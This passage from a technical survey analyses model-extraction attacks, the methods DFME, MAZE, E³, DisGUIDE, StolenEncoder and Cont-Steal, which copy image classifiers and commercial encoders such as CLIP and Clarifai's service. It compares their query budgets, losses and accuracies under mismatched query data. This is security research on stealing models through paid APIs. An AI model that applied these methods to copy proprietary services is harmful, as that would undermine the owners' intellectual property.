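DFME's copy of the CIFAR-10 target reached 88.1% accuracy with 20 million queries, and its copy of the SVHN target reached 95.2% with 2 million. The generator's synthetic images did not visibly resemble the training data, so these results are evidence against the claim that copying a model for a hard task requires queries similar to its training data.

DFME was more accurate than the worst surrogate datasets in the experiment but less accurate than the best ones. On CIFAR-10, it beat the 66.6% obtained by querying with house numbers, but it used 400 times as many queries and did worse than 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, which had given 93.5%. On SVHN, it did slightly worse than 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, which had given 96.0% with one-fortieth of the queries. Nguyen and colleagues leave public datasets out of their own comparison, saying that Truong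 and colleagues had already shown DFME to be more accurate. But both sets of photographs had beaten DFME.

MAZE's results were also mixed. With 30 million queries, it beat the surrogate images on Fashion-MNIST (82.9% against 47.3%) and CIFAR-10 (89.9% against 82.6%). The difference on SVHN was small, and on traffic signs MAZE reached 88.3%, slightly less than CIFAR-10 photographs did. Results improved when Kariyappa and colleagues gave the generator 100 of the target's training images to imitate. The copies then reached between 97% and 100% of their targets' accuracy, using between one twenty-fourth and one half as many queries.

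Truong and colleagues report a far lower figure for MAZE on CIFAR-10, 45.6%. They got it by trying to reproduce the method from the published description, after its inventors declined to share their code. Sanyal and colleagues later listed 45.6% as MAZE's result without this explanation. DFME also did poorly when Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024) reran it on two CIFAR-10 targets in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, and when Nguyen and colleagues reran it on another.

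| Method | Who ran it | Queries | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | its inventors | 30 million | 92.3% | 89.9% |
| MAZE | others, 2020 | 20 million | 95.5% | 45.6% |
| DFME | its inventors | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| DFME | its inventors | 30 million | 95.5% | 89.9% |
| DFME | others, 2024 | 20 million | 95.0% | 40.6% |
| DFME | others, 2024 | 20 million | 95.9% | 31.2% |
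| DFME | others, 2025 | 30 million | 95.6% | 59.1% |

In the papers that introduced them, the two methods perform about equally well at 30 million queries, and MAZE comes closer to its own target. Neither result has held up in these reruns. Truong and colleagues warn that accuracy can be sensitive to the training settings, and they don't count the queries needed to tune those settings.

Nguyen and colleagues point to another factor that may have contributed to DFME's poor results in their rerun, though they did not test it separately. A generator of this kind produces pixel values between −1 and 1. They found that a later method, DisGUIDE, had been tested on targets whose training images the experimenters had rescaled to the same range. They did not rescale the images in any of their own experiments, because a real attacker would rarely know the right range.

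### The return to public photographs

Zhu and colleagues returned to using real photographs as queries. Their method, E³, reached 94.37% on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 queries, compared with 40.61% for their rerun of DFME with 20 million. The target was a ResNet-18 with 94.97% accuracy that returned full posteriors, and the copy had the same architecture. Against a ResNet-34 target, the copy reached 94.01%.

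E³'s lead of over 50 points depends on the poor rerun. Against the 88.1% that Truong and colleagues published, the lead is about six points. E³ would still be the better attack, because it used one two-hundredth of the queries and a service may charge for each one.

E³ combines four techniques:

- it chooses photographs from ImageNet whose class names are close in meaning to the target's class names, as judged by a language model;
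- it softens the target's posteriors with a very high temperature;
- it trains the copy on small, cropped versions of the images before using the full size;
- after the attack, it adjusts the copy's last layer using the unlabelled images that the copy meets in use.

The selection improved accuracy by only 0.37 points over random ImageNet photographs, so random ones must have given about 94.0%. The last technique, test-time adaptation, added 0.02 points for the ResNet-18 target and 0.07 for the ResNet-34. The gain was larger, 0.52 points, when the researchers added noise to the test images.

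Better training probably accounts for much more of the advantage over earlier attacks. When Zhu and colleagues gave both E³ and Knockoff Nets 50,000 in-distribution images, E³ reached 95.48% and Knockoff Nets 91.56%. The selection and the test-time adaptation play no part in that setting. Without the training on small images, E³ still reached 94.11%, which leaves the high temperature as the main suspect. (Zhu and colleagues claim to be the first to show that an attacker who sees only probabilities can apply a temperature. Truong and colleagues had already searched over temperatures in their surrogate experiment, and had recovered logits from probabilities in much the same way.)

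The in-distribution results also give a mismatch gap for ImageNet photographs:

| Target (ResNet-18) | Target's accuracy | E³, 50,000 in-distribution images | E³, 100,000 ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.97% | 95.48% | 94.37% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.33% | 78.37% | 72.31% |

The gap is 1.1 points for CIFAR-10 and 6.1 for CIFAR-100, which has more classes, as expected from the difficulty argument. But most of the CIFAR-100 gap comes from the training on small images, which hurt the copy when the queries were mismatched. Without that step, the CIFAR-100 gap was 1.0 points, and the CIFAR-10 copy made from ImageNet was 0.1 points better than the one made from in-distribution images. These figures all understate the mismatch gap, because the ImageNet copies had twice as many queries.

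Zhu and colleagues call E³ a data-free attack, but Zhao and colleagues reserve the term for attacks that use no real data, which excludes E³. ImageNet is also related to CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. The experiment does show that an attacker with a large public photo collection has little reason to train a generator when the target classifies everyday objects. It leaves open what happens when the target's images resemble nothing in the collection, the case Truong and colleagues had in mind. E³ also chooses photographs by class name, so the attacker must know the names, which the attack in *Knockoff Nets* does not require.

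### Generators that see only labels

The gradient estimate in MAZE and DFME compares the target's outputs before and after a tiny change to an image. It fails if the target returns only labels, because such a change almost never alters the label, and two identical labels give no information about the gradient.

Sanyal and colleagues got around this by using the copy's gradients in place of the target's. They also trained the generator to produce images that resembled a surrogate dataset and that the copy would assign evenly to all classes. With 8 million label-only queries, they copied a CIFAR-10 target of 95.59% accuracy using several surrogate datasets:

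| What the generator imitated | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Computer-drawn shapes | 84.51% |
| SVHN | 84.83% |
| Ten unrelated classes of CIFAR-100 | 85.53% |
| Forty unrelated classes of CIFAR-100 | 92.06% |

Images of house numbers worked hardly better than images of overlapping triangles, rectangles and ellipses on a plain background. Images from the 40 CIFAR-100 classes had given poor results when an attacker sent them directly, but a later attack that generated varied queries from them produced a copy within four points of its target. The two attacks used different networks, but the contrast suggests that unrelated photographs can supply most of what a copy needs if the attacker can turn them into millions of varied queries.

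Variety also mattered for the drawn shapes. Against a slightly weaker target, large shapes alone gave 80.34%, small shapes alone 56.30%, and both together 85.92%.

The same drawn shapes worked much less well as queries when the task was harder. This is a cleaner test of task difficulty than the one by Truong and colleagues, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images have the same format and origin. With ResNet-18 models throughout, the copy reached 92% of the target's accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 55% on CIFAR-100 (43.56% against 78.52%), even though the CIFAR-100 attack had 10 million queries and the CIFAR-10 attack had 8 million. When the generator imitated CIFAR-10 photographs instead of shapes, the CIFAR-100 copy's accuracy rose to 72.83%, or 93% of its target's.

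DisGUIDE (Rosenthal et al., 2023) trains two copies of the target at once and uses the generator to produce images on which they disagree. When the copies disagree, at least one must differ from the target, so the attacker can find useful images without querying the target and use the whole query budget to train the copies.

Nguyen and colleagues found that a DisGUIDE copy's accuracy swings widely as the generator changes. In one run on CIFAR-10, it was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. An attacker with no in-distribution test images can't tell a good moment to stop from a bad one. Their own method, MetaDFME, makes the generator's images change less from one round to the next. In the following comparison DFME received posteriors, while the other two methods received only labels and had at most half as many queries:

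| Target's training data | Target | DFME | DisGUIDE | MetaDFME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.1% | 55.8% | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| SVHN | 96.5% | 86.3% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 59.1% | 81.8% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3% | 24.3% | 50.2% | 56.4% |

The copies get worse as the task gets harder from SVHN to CIFAR-100, but MNIST is an exception. All three methods copied the MNIST target less well than the SVHN target, even though both were LeNet networks and clean handwritten digits are surely no harder to read than photographed house numbers. The MNIST attacks had somewhat fewer queries, but another reason may be that MNIST digits occupy a small and unusual part of the space of possible images. A copy could then match the target on most of a generator's images and still misclassify real digits. The same may be true of Fashion-MNIST, whose images also have plain backgrounds.

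Other label-only methods try to get more from each query. Pei, Lyu and colleagues found that earlier generators often produced images the copy was already confident about, so their method in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (2024) generates images close to the target's boundaries between classes. *CaBaGe* (2024) uses several generators and works out the number of classes during the attack. It improved on DisGUIDE's best accuracy by 1.35% on CIFAR-10 and 5.73% on CIFAR-100. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), data-free extraction has also spread beyond image models.

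The latest methods start with an image generator already trained on real pictures instead of an untrained one. *DiMEx* criticises DFME for wasting many queries on early images that are little more than noise, and starts from a diffusion model instead. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) similarly queries the target with images that Stable Diffusion makes from written prompts.

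## 2022: encoders copied from their embeddings with mismatched images

An encoder returns an embedding of hundreds or thousands of numbers, whereas a classifier returns at most one probability for each of its classes. Customers use the embeddings to build their own classifiers. By 2022, companies such as OpenAI, Cohere and Clarifai were selling embeddings by the query, and several research groups tried to copy such encoders. With mismatched images, they often got better copies when the target returned embeddings than when it returned labels, though some of the experiments make the difference look larger than it is.

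Mismatch is also harder to define for encoders than for classifiers. A classifier has one task, so its training images and the images used to test a copy usually come from the same distribution. An encoder is trained on one collection of images and then used for many downstream tasks, so the attacker's images can resemble the pretraining data, the data for a downstream task, both or neither.

### Copying by matching embeddings

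Most of the targets in these studies learned without labels, by contrastive learning. SimCLR, a common method, makes two altered versions of each photograph by cropping it, flipping it and changing its colours, then adjusts the encoder so that the two versions get similar embeddings and different photographs get dissimilar ones. The encoder therefore learns features that distinguish one picture from another and are little affected by the alterations.

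The simplest attack sends the surrogate images to the target and trains the copy g to return the same embeddings as the target f, using the squared error

L = Σₓ ‖f(x) − g(x)‖²

If the target's embedding of a photograph is (2, 0, −1) and the copy's is (1, 0, 1), the squared differences add 1 + 0 + 4 = 5 to the loss. An attacker whose encoder differed from the target only by a linear map could solve for that map from a limited number of replies, as Tramèr and colleagues had done for logistic regression. Normally the copy must also learn the features.

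An embedding doesn't specify a class, so researchers keep the copied encoder unchanged, train a small downstream classifier on top of it, and judge the copy by how well that classifier performs. This procedure gives the copy labelled training data for the task, which a copied classifier doesn't get.

### What an embedding contains

A label from ten classes carries at most log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits, and it carries that much only if all ten labels are equally common. If 90% of the surrogate images get one label and the other nine labels share the rest equally, the average label carries about 0.8 bits. A posterior over ten classes contains nine independent numbers, since the ten probabilities sum to 1. The encoders in these studies typically returned 512 numbers for a small image and 1,024 or 2,048 for a large one.

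The numbers in an embedding are also not tied to the classes of a task. Suppose a target computes two features, pointedness and roundness, and a classifier built on it answers "cat" if pointedness is higher and "car" otherwise. Three photographs of houses have the embeddings (0.1, 0.9), (0.3, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.6). The classifier labels all three "car", so a copy trained on the labels could learn to answer "car" every time. A copy trained on the embeddings has to learn how both features vary between houses, and may be able to compute them for a cat as a result.

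Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, tested whether returning less information in each reply would protect an encoder. Their target, pretrained on CIFAR-10, returned embeddings of 512 numbers, and they tested the copies on traffic signs. A copy trained on complete embeddings reached 79.4% accuracy. Accuracy was 78.7% when the target returned only the 100 largest numbers and set the rest to zero, 61.4% with the ten largest, and 21.1% with only the largest. Rounding every number to one decimal place gave 77.1%. The attacker therefore needs many numbers from each reply, but they don't have to be precise, whereas an attacker who solves for a model's exact parameters needs precise ones.

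### Labels and embeddings compared

Sha and colleagues tested directly whether embeddings make an attacker less dependent on in-distribution images. They pretrained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and three other contrastive methods, then added a linear layer to each encoder to make a CIFAR-10 classifier. One attacker saw only the classifier's output, and the other saw the encoder's embeddings. For the SimCLR encoder, the copies agreed with the target on the following shares of CIFAR-10 test images:

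| Surrogate dataset | Copy from labels | Copy from embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.2% | 78.5% |
| SVHN | 19.2% | 50.7% |
| Mismatch gap | 52.0 points | 27.8 points |

Switching from labels to embeddings raised agreement by 7.3 points with in-distribution images and by 31.5 points with house numbers, which cut the gap between them by almost half. When the attacker saw only labels, Fashion-MNIST images gave 18.2% agreement, about as low as house numbers. With STL-10 images, the copy had 35.9% accuracy when it learned from posteriors and 50.0% with embeddings. Embeddings gave the better copy for all four pretraining methods.

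Sha and colleagues attribute the advantage to the richer information in embeddings, but part of the advantage may come from the test procedure. After copying an encoder using images of house numbers, the researchers train its last layer on labelled CIFAR-10 images. The copied classifier's last layer, however, learns only from the labels that the target gave to the house numbers. If those labels covered few of the ten classes, the copied classifier would fail even if its earlier layers had learned something useful.

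A fairer comparison would train a new last layer for both copies. Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) did this for another SimCLR encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*. The copy made from labels reached 65.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without a new last layer and 66.9% with one, while a copy made from embeddings reached 75.5%, so embeddings kept most of their advantage. But the embedding copy was made from 9,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a new last layer probably helps least when the queries already cover every class. It might improve a copy made from house numbers much more, so the fall in the gap from 52.0 to 27.8 points is an upper estimate of what the richer replies contribute.

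The copies of the classifier were also poor by the standards of other attacks. Sha and colleagues got 35.9% from posteriors and STL-10 images, while Zhu and colleagues reached about 94% on a CIFAR-10 classifier using posteriors and 100,000 ImageNet photographs. The targets, the training methods and probably the number of images differed, but a stronger attack on the classifier would still have reduced the advantage of using embeddings.

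Similarity between datasets also makes it hard to explain why STL-10 queries did no better than SVHN queries. STL-10 shares nine classes with CIFAR-10 and SVHN shares none, yet copies made from embeddings agreed with the target on 49.9% of test images with STL-10 queries and 50.7% with SVHN queries. SVHN may have made up for its less similar images by having more of them. It has about 73,000 training images, while STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled ones, although it also offers 100,000 unlabelled ones. The training method may also have lowered the STL-10 result, which rose by more than 26 points after a later change to the method.

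### StolenEncoder

Liu and colleagues wanted to copy an encoder with few queries, so they gave the attacker a surrogate dataset 5% as large as the target's pretraining dataset, or 2,500 images for a CIFAR-10 encoder. The copy was a ResNet-34 that started from random weights.

Their loss has two terms. The first asks the copy to match the target's embedding of each image x, as before. The second asks the copy to return that same embedding for an altered version A(x), which may be flipped, recoloured or turned grey:

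L = (1/N) · Σₓ ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ + λ · (1/N) · Σₓ ‖f(x) − g(A(x))‖

Here N is the number of surrogate images, and λ, which the researchers set to 20, gives the second term much more weight than the first. (They used the ordinary distance instead of its square.)

The second term uses f(x) in place of f(A(x)), the target's embedding of the altered image. The attacker assumes the two are close because contrastive learning has trained the target to ignore such alterations. Each of the 100 passes through the data uses new alterations, so querying the target on all of them would take 252,500 queries instead of 2,500.

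Liu and colleagues included two useful controls. In one, the attacker pretrained an encoder with SimCLR on the same 2,500 ImageNet photographs and never queried the target. In the other, the attacker used only the first term of the loss. The table gives the accuracy on traffic signs for a target pretrained on CIFAR-10:

| Encoder | Queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Target | – | 80.67% |
| SimCLR on the surrogate images, no target | 0 | 71.40% |
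| Copy, first term only | 2,500 | 51.50% |
| Copy, both terms | 2,500 | 79.17% |
| Copy, both terms, target queried on altered images | 252,500 | 79.11% |

Training a copy to match the target's embeddings of unaltered images produced a worse encoder than training without using the target. With so few images, the copy could presumably reproduce the target's embeddings without learning features that carry over to new images. Adding the alterations raised accuracy by almost 28 points, and the extra 250,000 queries did not raise it further.

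The control without the target also shows that little of the copy's final accuracy is evidence of copying, since an attacker could get 71.40% without sending any queries. The target's embeddings added 7.8 points and closed about 84% of the remaining distance to the target. The attack clearly worked, but saying that "the copy reached 98% of the target's accuracy" makes it sound as if nearly all of the copy's ability came from the target.

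Sha and colleagues reran StolenEncoder on their own SimCLR encoder and tested the copies on CIFAR-10, the dataset that the target had learned from:

| Attack | Agreement, CIFAR-10 queries | Agreement, STL-10 queries | Mismatch gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on embeddings | 78.5% | 49.9% | 28.6 points |
| StolenEncoder | 81.1% | 76.6% | 4.5 points |

The new loss made little difference with in-distribution queries but removed most of the mismatch gap with STL-10 queries. The attacker got a much better copy from the same STL-10 images by training on altered versions of them, so a large gap under plain squared error doesn't mean that the images lack the necessary information.

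### Does the distribution of the queries matter?

Liu and colleagues concluded that their attack is about equally effective whether or not the attacker knows the distribution of the pretraining data. They compared queries from the target's own pretraining images, unused images from the same dataset, and ImageNet photographs. The results for the last two, again on traffic signs, were as follows (Food-101 is a collection of photographs of 101 dishes):

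| Target's pretraining data | Target | Copy, unused images from that dataset | Copy, ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 74.97% | 73.81% | 74.57% |
| Food-101 | 79.69% | 77.95% | 78.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.67% | 78.84% | 79.43% |

Copies made with the pretraining images themselves reached 78.20% for Food-101 and 78.81% for CIFAR-10. Copies made with ImageNet scored slightly higher than those made with unused images every time, so the measured mismatch gap is negative. The differences are too small to mean much, since each figure has a standard error of about 0.4 points on the 12,630 test images, and two runs of the standard attack on the CIFAR-10 encoder differed by 0.26 points.

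For the STL-10 encoder, the comparison barely involves mismatched data, because STL-10's photographs came from ImageNet. CIFAR-10's photographs didn't, but ImageNet has many images of the same kinds of animals and vehicles. Food-101 is the best test of the three, since most ImageNet photographs don't show food. Still, ImageNet is very varied, and varied photographs had also worked well for copying classifiers. The comparison doesn't include a narrow surrogate dataset such as house numbers.

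Testing on traffic signs could also hide differences. Photographs of dishes have no obvious advantage over other photographs for learning to classify traffic signs, even if the target was trained on dishes. A copy made with mismatched images might fail to reproduce what the target learned about food, and this test would not reveal it. The test also could not show a large gap, because the encoder that never used the CIFAR-10 target was only about nine points behind that target.

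Dziedzic and colleagues used a narrower surrogate dataset and more varied tests. They copied their CIFAR-10 encoder by squared error, with either CIFAR-10 images or SVHN house numbers:

| Encoder | Test on CIFAR-10 | Test on STL-10 | Test on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 79.0% | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| Copy, 9,000 CIFAR-10 images | 75.5% | 64.8% | 58.8% |
| Copy, 10,000 house numbers | 59.3% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
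| Copy, 50,000 house numbers | 61.6% | 52.7% | 59.3% |

At nearly equal query budgets, the mismatch gap is 16.2 points on CIFAR-10, 14.8 on STL-10 and 0.8 on SVHN. Sending five times as many house-number images barely reduced the gaps on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. If the copies had been tested only on reading digits, the query distribution would have seemed irrelevant here too.

The CIFAR-10 column overstates how well the first copy performs, because the copy's 9,000 queries came from the CIFAR-10 test set, so it learned the target's embeddings for most of the test images. The STL-10 column doesn't have this problem, and the gap there is almost as large.

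With an ImageNet encoder as the target, querying with 50,000 CIFAR-10 images produced a better copy on some tests than querying with 50,000 of the encoder's own pretraining images. The CIFAR-10 queries gave 75.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.0% for the ImageNet queries, but did worse on STL-10, with 27.3% against 49.5%. The copies were erratic, and one made with 50,000 images from another part of ImageNet scored 13.1% on STL-10, barely better than guessing. Training with squared error may therefore have worked badly on this larger target.

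### Large public encoders

Liu and colleagues also attacked three encoders that others had trained: Google's ImageNet encoder, OpenAI's CLIP and a paid service from Clarifai. CLIP had learned from 400 million images with accompanying text, and the researchers copied only the half that processes images. They used STL-10 for all three attacks. Each cell gives the target's accuracy, then the copy's:

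| Target | Queries | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet encoder | 64,058 | 98.2% / 98.7% | 91.5% / 89.9% | 72.7% / 78.6% | 75.3% / 77.0% |
| CLIP | 113,000 | 98.7% / 96.6% | 90.4% / 84.8% | 70.9% / 71.3% | 80.5% / 74.5% |
| Clarifai | 5,000 | 97.4% / 97.0% | 89.6% / 88.2% | 67.2% / 68.4% | 61.0% / 58.2% |

The copies reached at least 93% of the target's accuracy in every case. Pretraining CLIP took 592 graphics processors 432 hours, and copying it took one processor 54 hours. Copying Clarifai's encoder cost $16 in queries, while building and testing the four downstream classifiers through the service cost $931.60.

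The ImageNet result provides little evidence about mismatch. Liu and colleagues chose STL-10 to avoid querying an ImageNet encoder with ImageNet photographs, but STL-10's pictures also come from ImageNet. Some of them may not have been used in pretraining, because ImageNet as a whole is much larger than the 1.3 million photographs used for that. CLIP's pretraining images are so varied that ordinary photographs are unlikely to be far outside their distribution, and the contents of Clarifai's pretraining data are unknown.

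The downstream tasks are also simple. Reading MNIST digits needs little from an encoder, and the researchers' classifier, with two hidden layers, can make up for some weaknesses in the embeddings. They report the control without a target for the CIFAR-10 encoder on traffic signs, but not an equivalent for CLIP, which would have shown how far an attacker gets with 113,000 STL-10 images alone. CLIP's copy fell about six points short on traffic signs and clothing, which shows that it had not captured everything.

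Sha and colleagues gave large encoders a harder test with natural images. They copied CLIP and two other public encoders, called ViT and MAE, by squared error, and measured agreement on CIFAR-10:

| Surrogate dataset | ViT | MAE | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74.5% | 55.5% | 81.5% |
| STL-10 | 55.3% | 45.1% | 55.0% |
| SVHN | 58.7% | 41.9% | 57.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 60.2% | 39.5% | 46.5% |

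Queries from CIFAR-10 gave the best copy of all three encoders, although CIFAR-10 was the downstream task and not the encoders' pretraining data. An attacker who cares about one downstream task may therefore do better with images from that task than with images chosen to resemble the pretraining data. The other three datasets ranked differently for each encoder. House numbers beat STL-10 for two of the encoders, as they had narrowly for the SimCLR encoder.

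### Copies that are more accurate than their targets

In the main experiments by Liu and colleagues, the copies were much better than their targets at reading house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The target pretrained on STL-10 reached 56.97% accuracy and its copy reached 73.50%. The figures were 62.22% and 77.50% with pretraining on Food-101, and 59.63% and 77.04% with pretraining on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues count these results as successes, with the copies at 125% to 129% of their targets' accuracy.

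Higher accuracy than the target's is a good result for an attacker who wants a good encoder, but it also proves that the copy didn't reproduce the target's behaviour on this task. On STL-10, the difference in accuracy means that the two could agree on at most 83.5% of test images, and possibly on as few as 30.5%. A perfect copy of the encoder, given an identical downstream classifier, would have had the target's accuracy of 56.97%.

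Liu and colleagues suspect that SVHN is more similar to the ImageNet photographs they used as queries than to the three pretraining datasets, and that the copies therefore learned better features for it. This is hard to believe for the STL-10 encoder, whose pretraining images came from ImageNet. It also doesn't fit their later test on Google's encoder, which was trained on ImageNet and queried with STL-10. The copy still scored higher on SVHN, 78.56% to 72.73%.

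The copies' training may also explain these results. SVHN images often include parts of neighbouring digits, and the correct answer is the digit in the centre. The targets had learned to give similar embeddings to different crops of a photograph, which may have made them worse at recording what is in the centre. The copies were trained on flipped and recoloured images but not on cropped ones. The copy's architecture can also matter. On traffic signs, a VGG-19 target reached only 26.88%, while its ResNet-34 copy reached 41.69%.

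Dziedzic and colleagues provide evidence that a copy can lose such a lead as it becomes more like its target. They again queried their CIFAR-10 encoder with house numbers, but trained the copy with a contrastive loss, which compares the embeddings of different images. With 10,000 queries, the copy reached 73.1% on SVHN, eight points above the target, but only 59.3% on CIFAR-10, almost 20 points below it. With 50,000 queries, its accuracy rose to 71.8% on CIFAR-10 and fell to 67.1% on SVHN, close to the target's 65.1%.

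### Comparing the embeddings themselves

Two encoders can be equally accurate and still return different embeddings. Dziedzic and colleagues used 9,000 CIFAR-10 queries to train one copy with squared error and another with a contrastive loss, and both reached 75.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The average distance from the target's embeddings was 26.6 for the squared-error copy and 44 for the contrastive copy. An encoder trained independently of the target, with a different random seed, was closer than the contrastive copy, at 34.1. The contrastive copy was further away partly because this kind of loss compares the directions of embeddings and ignores their lengths.

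Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, argue that a single downstream task can't measure how similar two encoders are, because it reduces each embedding to one label and also depends on the data and training of the downstream classifier. They propose to compare directions with the cosine similarity. For a target embedding a and a copy's embedding b of the same image, it is

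sim(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers subtract each encoder's average embedding before computing the similarity, then take the absolute value and average it over 20,000 of the target's pretraining images. For embeddings a and b scaled to length 1, the squared distance is 2 · (1 − sim(a, b)), so squared error and cosine similarity measure the same thing.

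Their copies of a CIFAR-10 encoder, made with a contrastive loss and 50,000 queries, show clearly how much the surrogate dataset can matter:

| Encoder | Cosine similarity to target | Test on CIFAR-10 | Test on STL-10 | Test on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 87.4% | 73.4% | 49.5% |
| Copy, CIFAR-10 queries | 0.95 | 84.8% | 70.7% | 52.4% |
| Copy, STL-10 queries | 0.92 | 86.8% | 73.0% | 49.8% |
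| Copy, SVHN queries | 0.50 | 61.2% | 51.7% | 54.8% |

A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees between the embeddings, 0.92 to 23 degrees and 0.50 to 60 degrees. Encoders trained independently on other data had similarities near zero, so the copy made with house-number queries did learn something about the target's response to animals and vehicles, but much less than the copy made with STL-10 queries. Of the four encoders, including the target, the house-number copy was the best at reading house numbers. STL-10 queries worked almost as well as CIFAR-10 queries, but this is a mild test of mismatch because the two datasets share nine classes.

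Cosine similarity also has a weakness, because it depends on the order of the numbers in each embedding. If an attacker shuffles the numbers in every embedding, the similarity drops from 0.50 to 0.002, though a downstream classifier trained on the shuffled embeddings would work about as well. Cosine similarity therefore measures copying well only when the copy is meant to return the target's numbers in their original order.

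For an ImageNet encoder, Dziedzic and colleagues also varied the number of queries. The table gives the cosine similarity to the target:

| Surrogate dataset | 10,000 queries | 50,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| STL-10 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.58 | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.32 | 0.43 | not reported | not reported |
| SVHN | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

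At 50,000 queries, house numbers did as well as ImageNet photographs, and STL-10 and CIFAR-10 beat both. The figures are noisy, as the fall in the first row shows, but the difference at 250,000 queries is much larger than the noise. By then, the copy trained with ImageNet photographs had reached 0.78, while the one trained with house numbers had barely improved since 50,000. A comparison with few queries can therefore suggest that the distribution hardly matters, because the copies are not yet good enough for the surrogate dataset to limit them. StolenEncoder compared query distributions using at most 5,250 images, although its loss was different and its copies may have reached their limit sooner.

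The downstream tests of these copies don't agree on which surrogate dataset is best:

| Encoder | Test on CIFAR-10 | Test on STL-10 | Test on SVHN | Test on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (ImageNet) | 90.3% | 94.9% | 79.4% | 91.9% |
| Copy, 250,000 ImageNet photographs | 80.0% | 85.8% | 71.5% | 90.2% |
| Copy, 60,000 CIFAR-10 images | 83.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% | 90.7% |
| Copy, 250,000 house numbers | 77.1% | 61.9% | 80.2% | 91.4% |

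On three of the tests, the best copy was the one made with the most similar query images: CIFAR-10 for CIFAR-10, ImageNet for STL-10, and house numbers for SVHN. The CIFAR-10 queries again included the test images. On Fashion-MNIST, which resembles none of the query sets, the three copies scored within 1.2 points of each other. The copy made with 250,000 house numbers scored slightly higher there than the one made with ImageNet, the target encoder's own pretraining data, but 24 points lower on STL-10.

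## 2022 to 2024: training losses that compare samples, and their effect on the mismatch gap

Squared error trains a copy on each image separately. Cont-Steal, an attack by Sha and colleagues, uses a loss that also compares the images with each other, much as contrastive learning does when training an encoder from scratch. With STL-10 queries, it raised agreement with a CIFAR-10 encoder from 49.9% to 82.9% and nearly closed the mismatch gap. But Cont-Steal differs from the squared-error attack in several ways, and later experiments suggest that comparing images may account for only a small part of the improvement.

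### The Cont-Steal loss

On each pass through the data, the attacker makes two randomly altered versions of every surrogate image. The target receives one version of image k and returns the embedding tₖ. The copy receives the other version and returns sₖ. For a batch of images, the loss on image k is

ℓ(k) = −log [ P / (P + T + S) ]

P = exp(sim(sₖ, tₖ)/τ)

T = Σᵢ exp(sim(sₖ, tᵢ)/τ), over the other images i

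S = Σᵢ exp(sim(sₖ, sᵢ)/τ), over the other images i

sim is cosine similarity and τ is a temperature. P is large when the copy's embedding points the same way as the target's embedding of the same image. T is large when the copy's embedding points towards the target's embeddings of other images, and S is large when it points towards the copy's own embeddings of other images. Training therefore pulls sₖ towards tₖ and pushes it away from both models' embeddings of the other images in the batch.

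With a batch of two images and τ = 0.1, the loss on one of them might be worked out as follows:

| The copy's embedding compared with | Similarity | exp(similarity/0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| The target's embedding of the same image | 0.8 | 2,981 |
| The target's embedding of the other image | 0.6 | 403 |
| The copy's embedding of the other image | 0.5 | 148 |

The first row makes up 2,981/3,533 = 84.4% of the total, so the loss is −log 0.844, or about 0.17. If both similarities to the other image rose to 0.8, the loss would be log 3, or 1.10. If both fell to zero, it would be less than 0.001. The squared error would be the same in all three cases because it doesn't depend on the other image. For embeddings of length 1, it is 2 · (1 − 0.8) = 0.4.

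Squared error is lowest when the copy reproduces the target exactly, but the Cont-Steal loss generally isn't. Suppose the target gives two photographs of cats similar embeddings, and the copy matches both. Turning sₖ, the copy's embedding of one cat, very slightly away from the other cat barely changes its similarity to the target's embedding tₖ, which is at its maximum, but lowers the other two terms by more. So the loss rewards the copy for separating the two cats more than the target does.

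### How the gain depends on the queries

Sha and colleagues found that Cont-Steal helped more when the queries were mismatched. For a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10, they report that Cont-Steal raised agreement by 5.5 points over squared error when the queries also came from CIFAR-10. They report gains of 20.7 and 21.4 points for mismatched queries, but name only STL-10 as a source of those queries. Their supplement gives larger gains of 33.0 points for STL-10 and 6.0 points for CIFAR-10.

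The discrepancy probably comes from the squared-error attack. Sha and colleagues say in their introduction that its agreement dropped by 16.9 points when they replaced CIFAR-10 queries with STL-10, which would leave it near 62%. Cont-Steal's result would then be about 21 points better, as in the main text. The supplement, however, lists the squared-error attack at 49.9%. Its mismatch gap was therefore either 17 or 29 points. In both versions, Cont-Steal's gain over squared error is several times as large with STL-10 queries as with CIFAR-10 queries.

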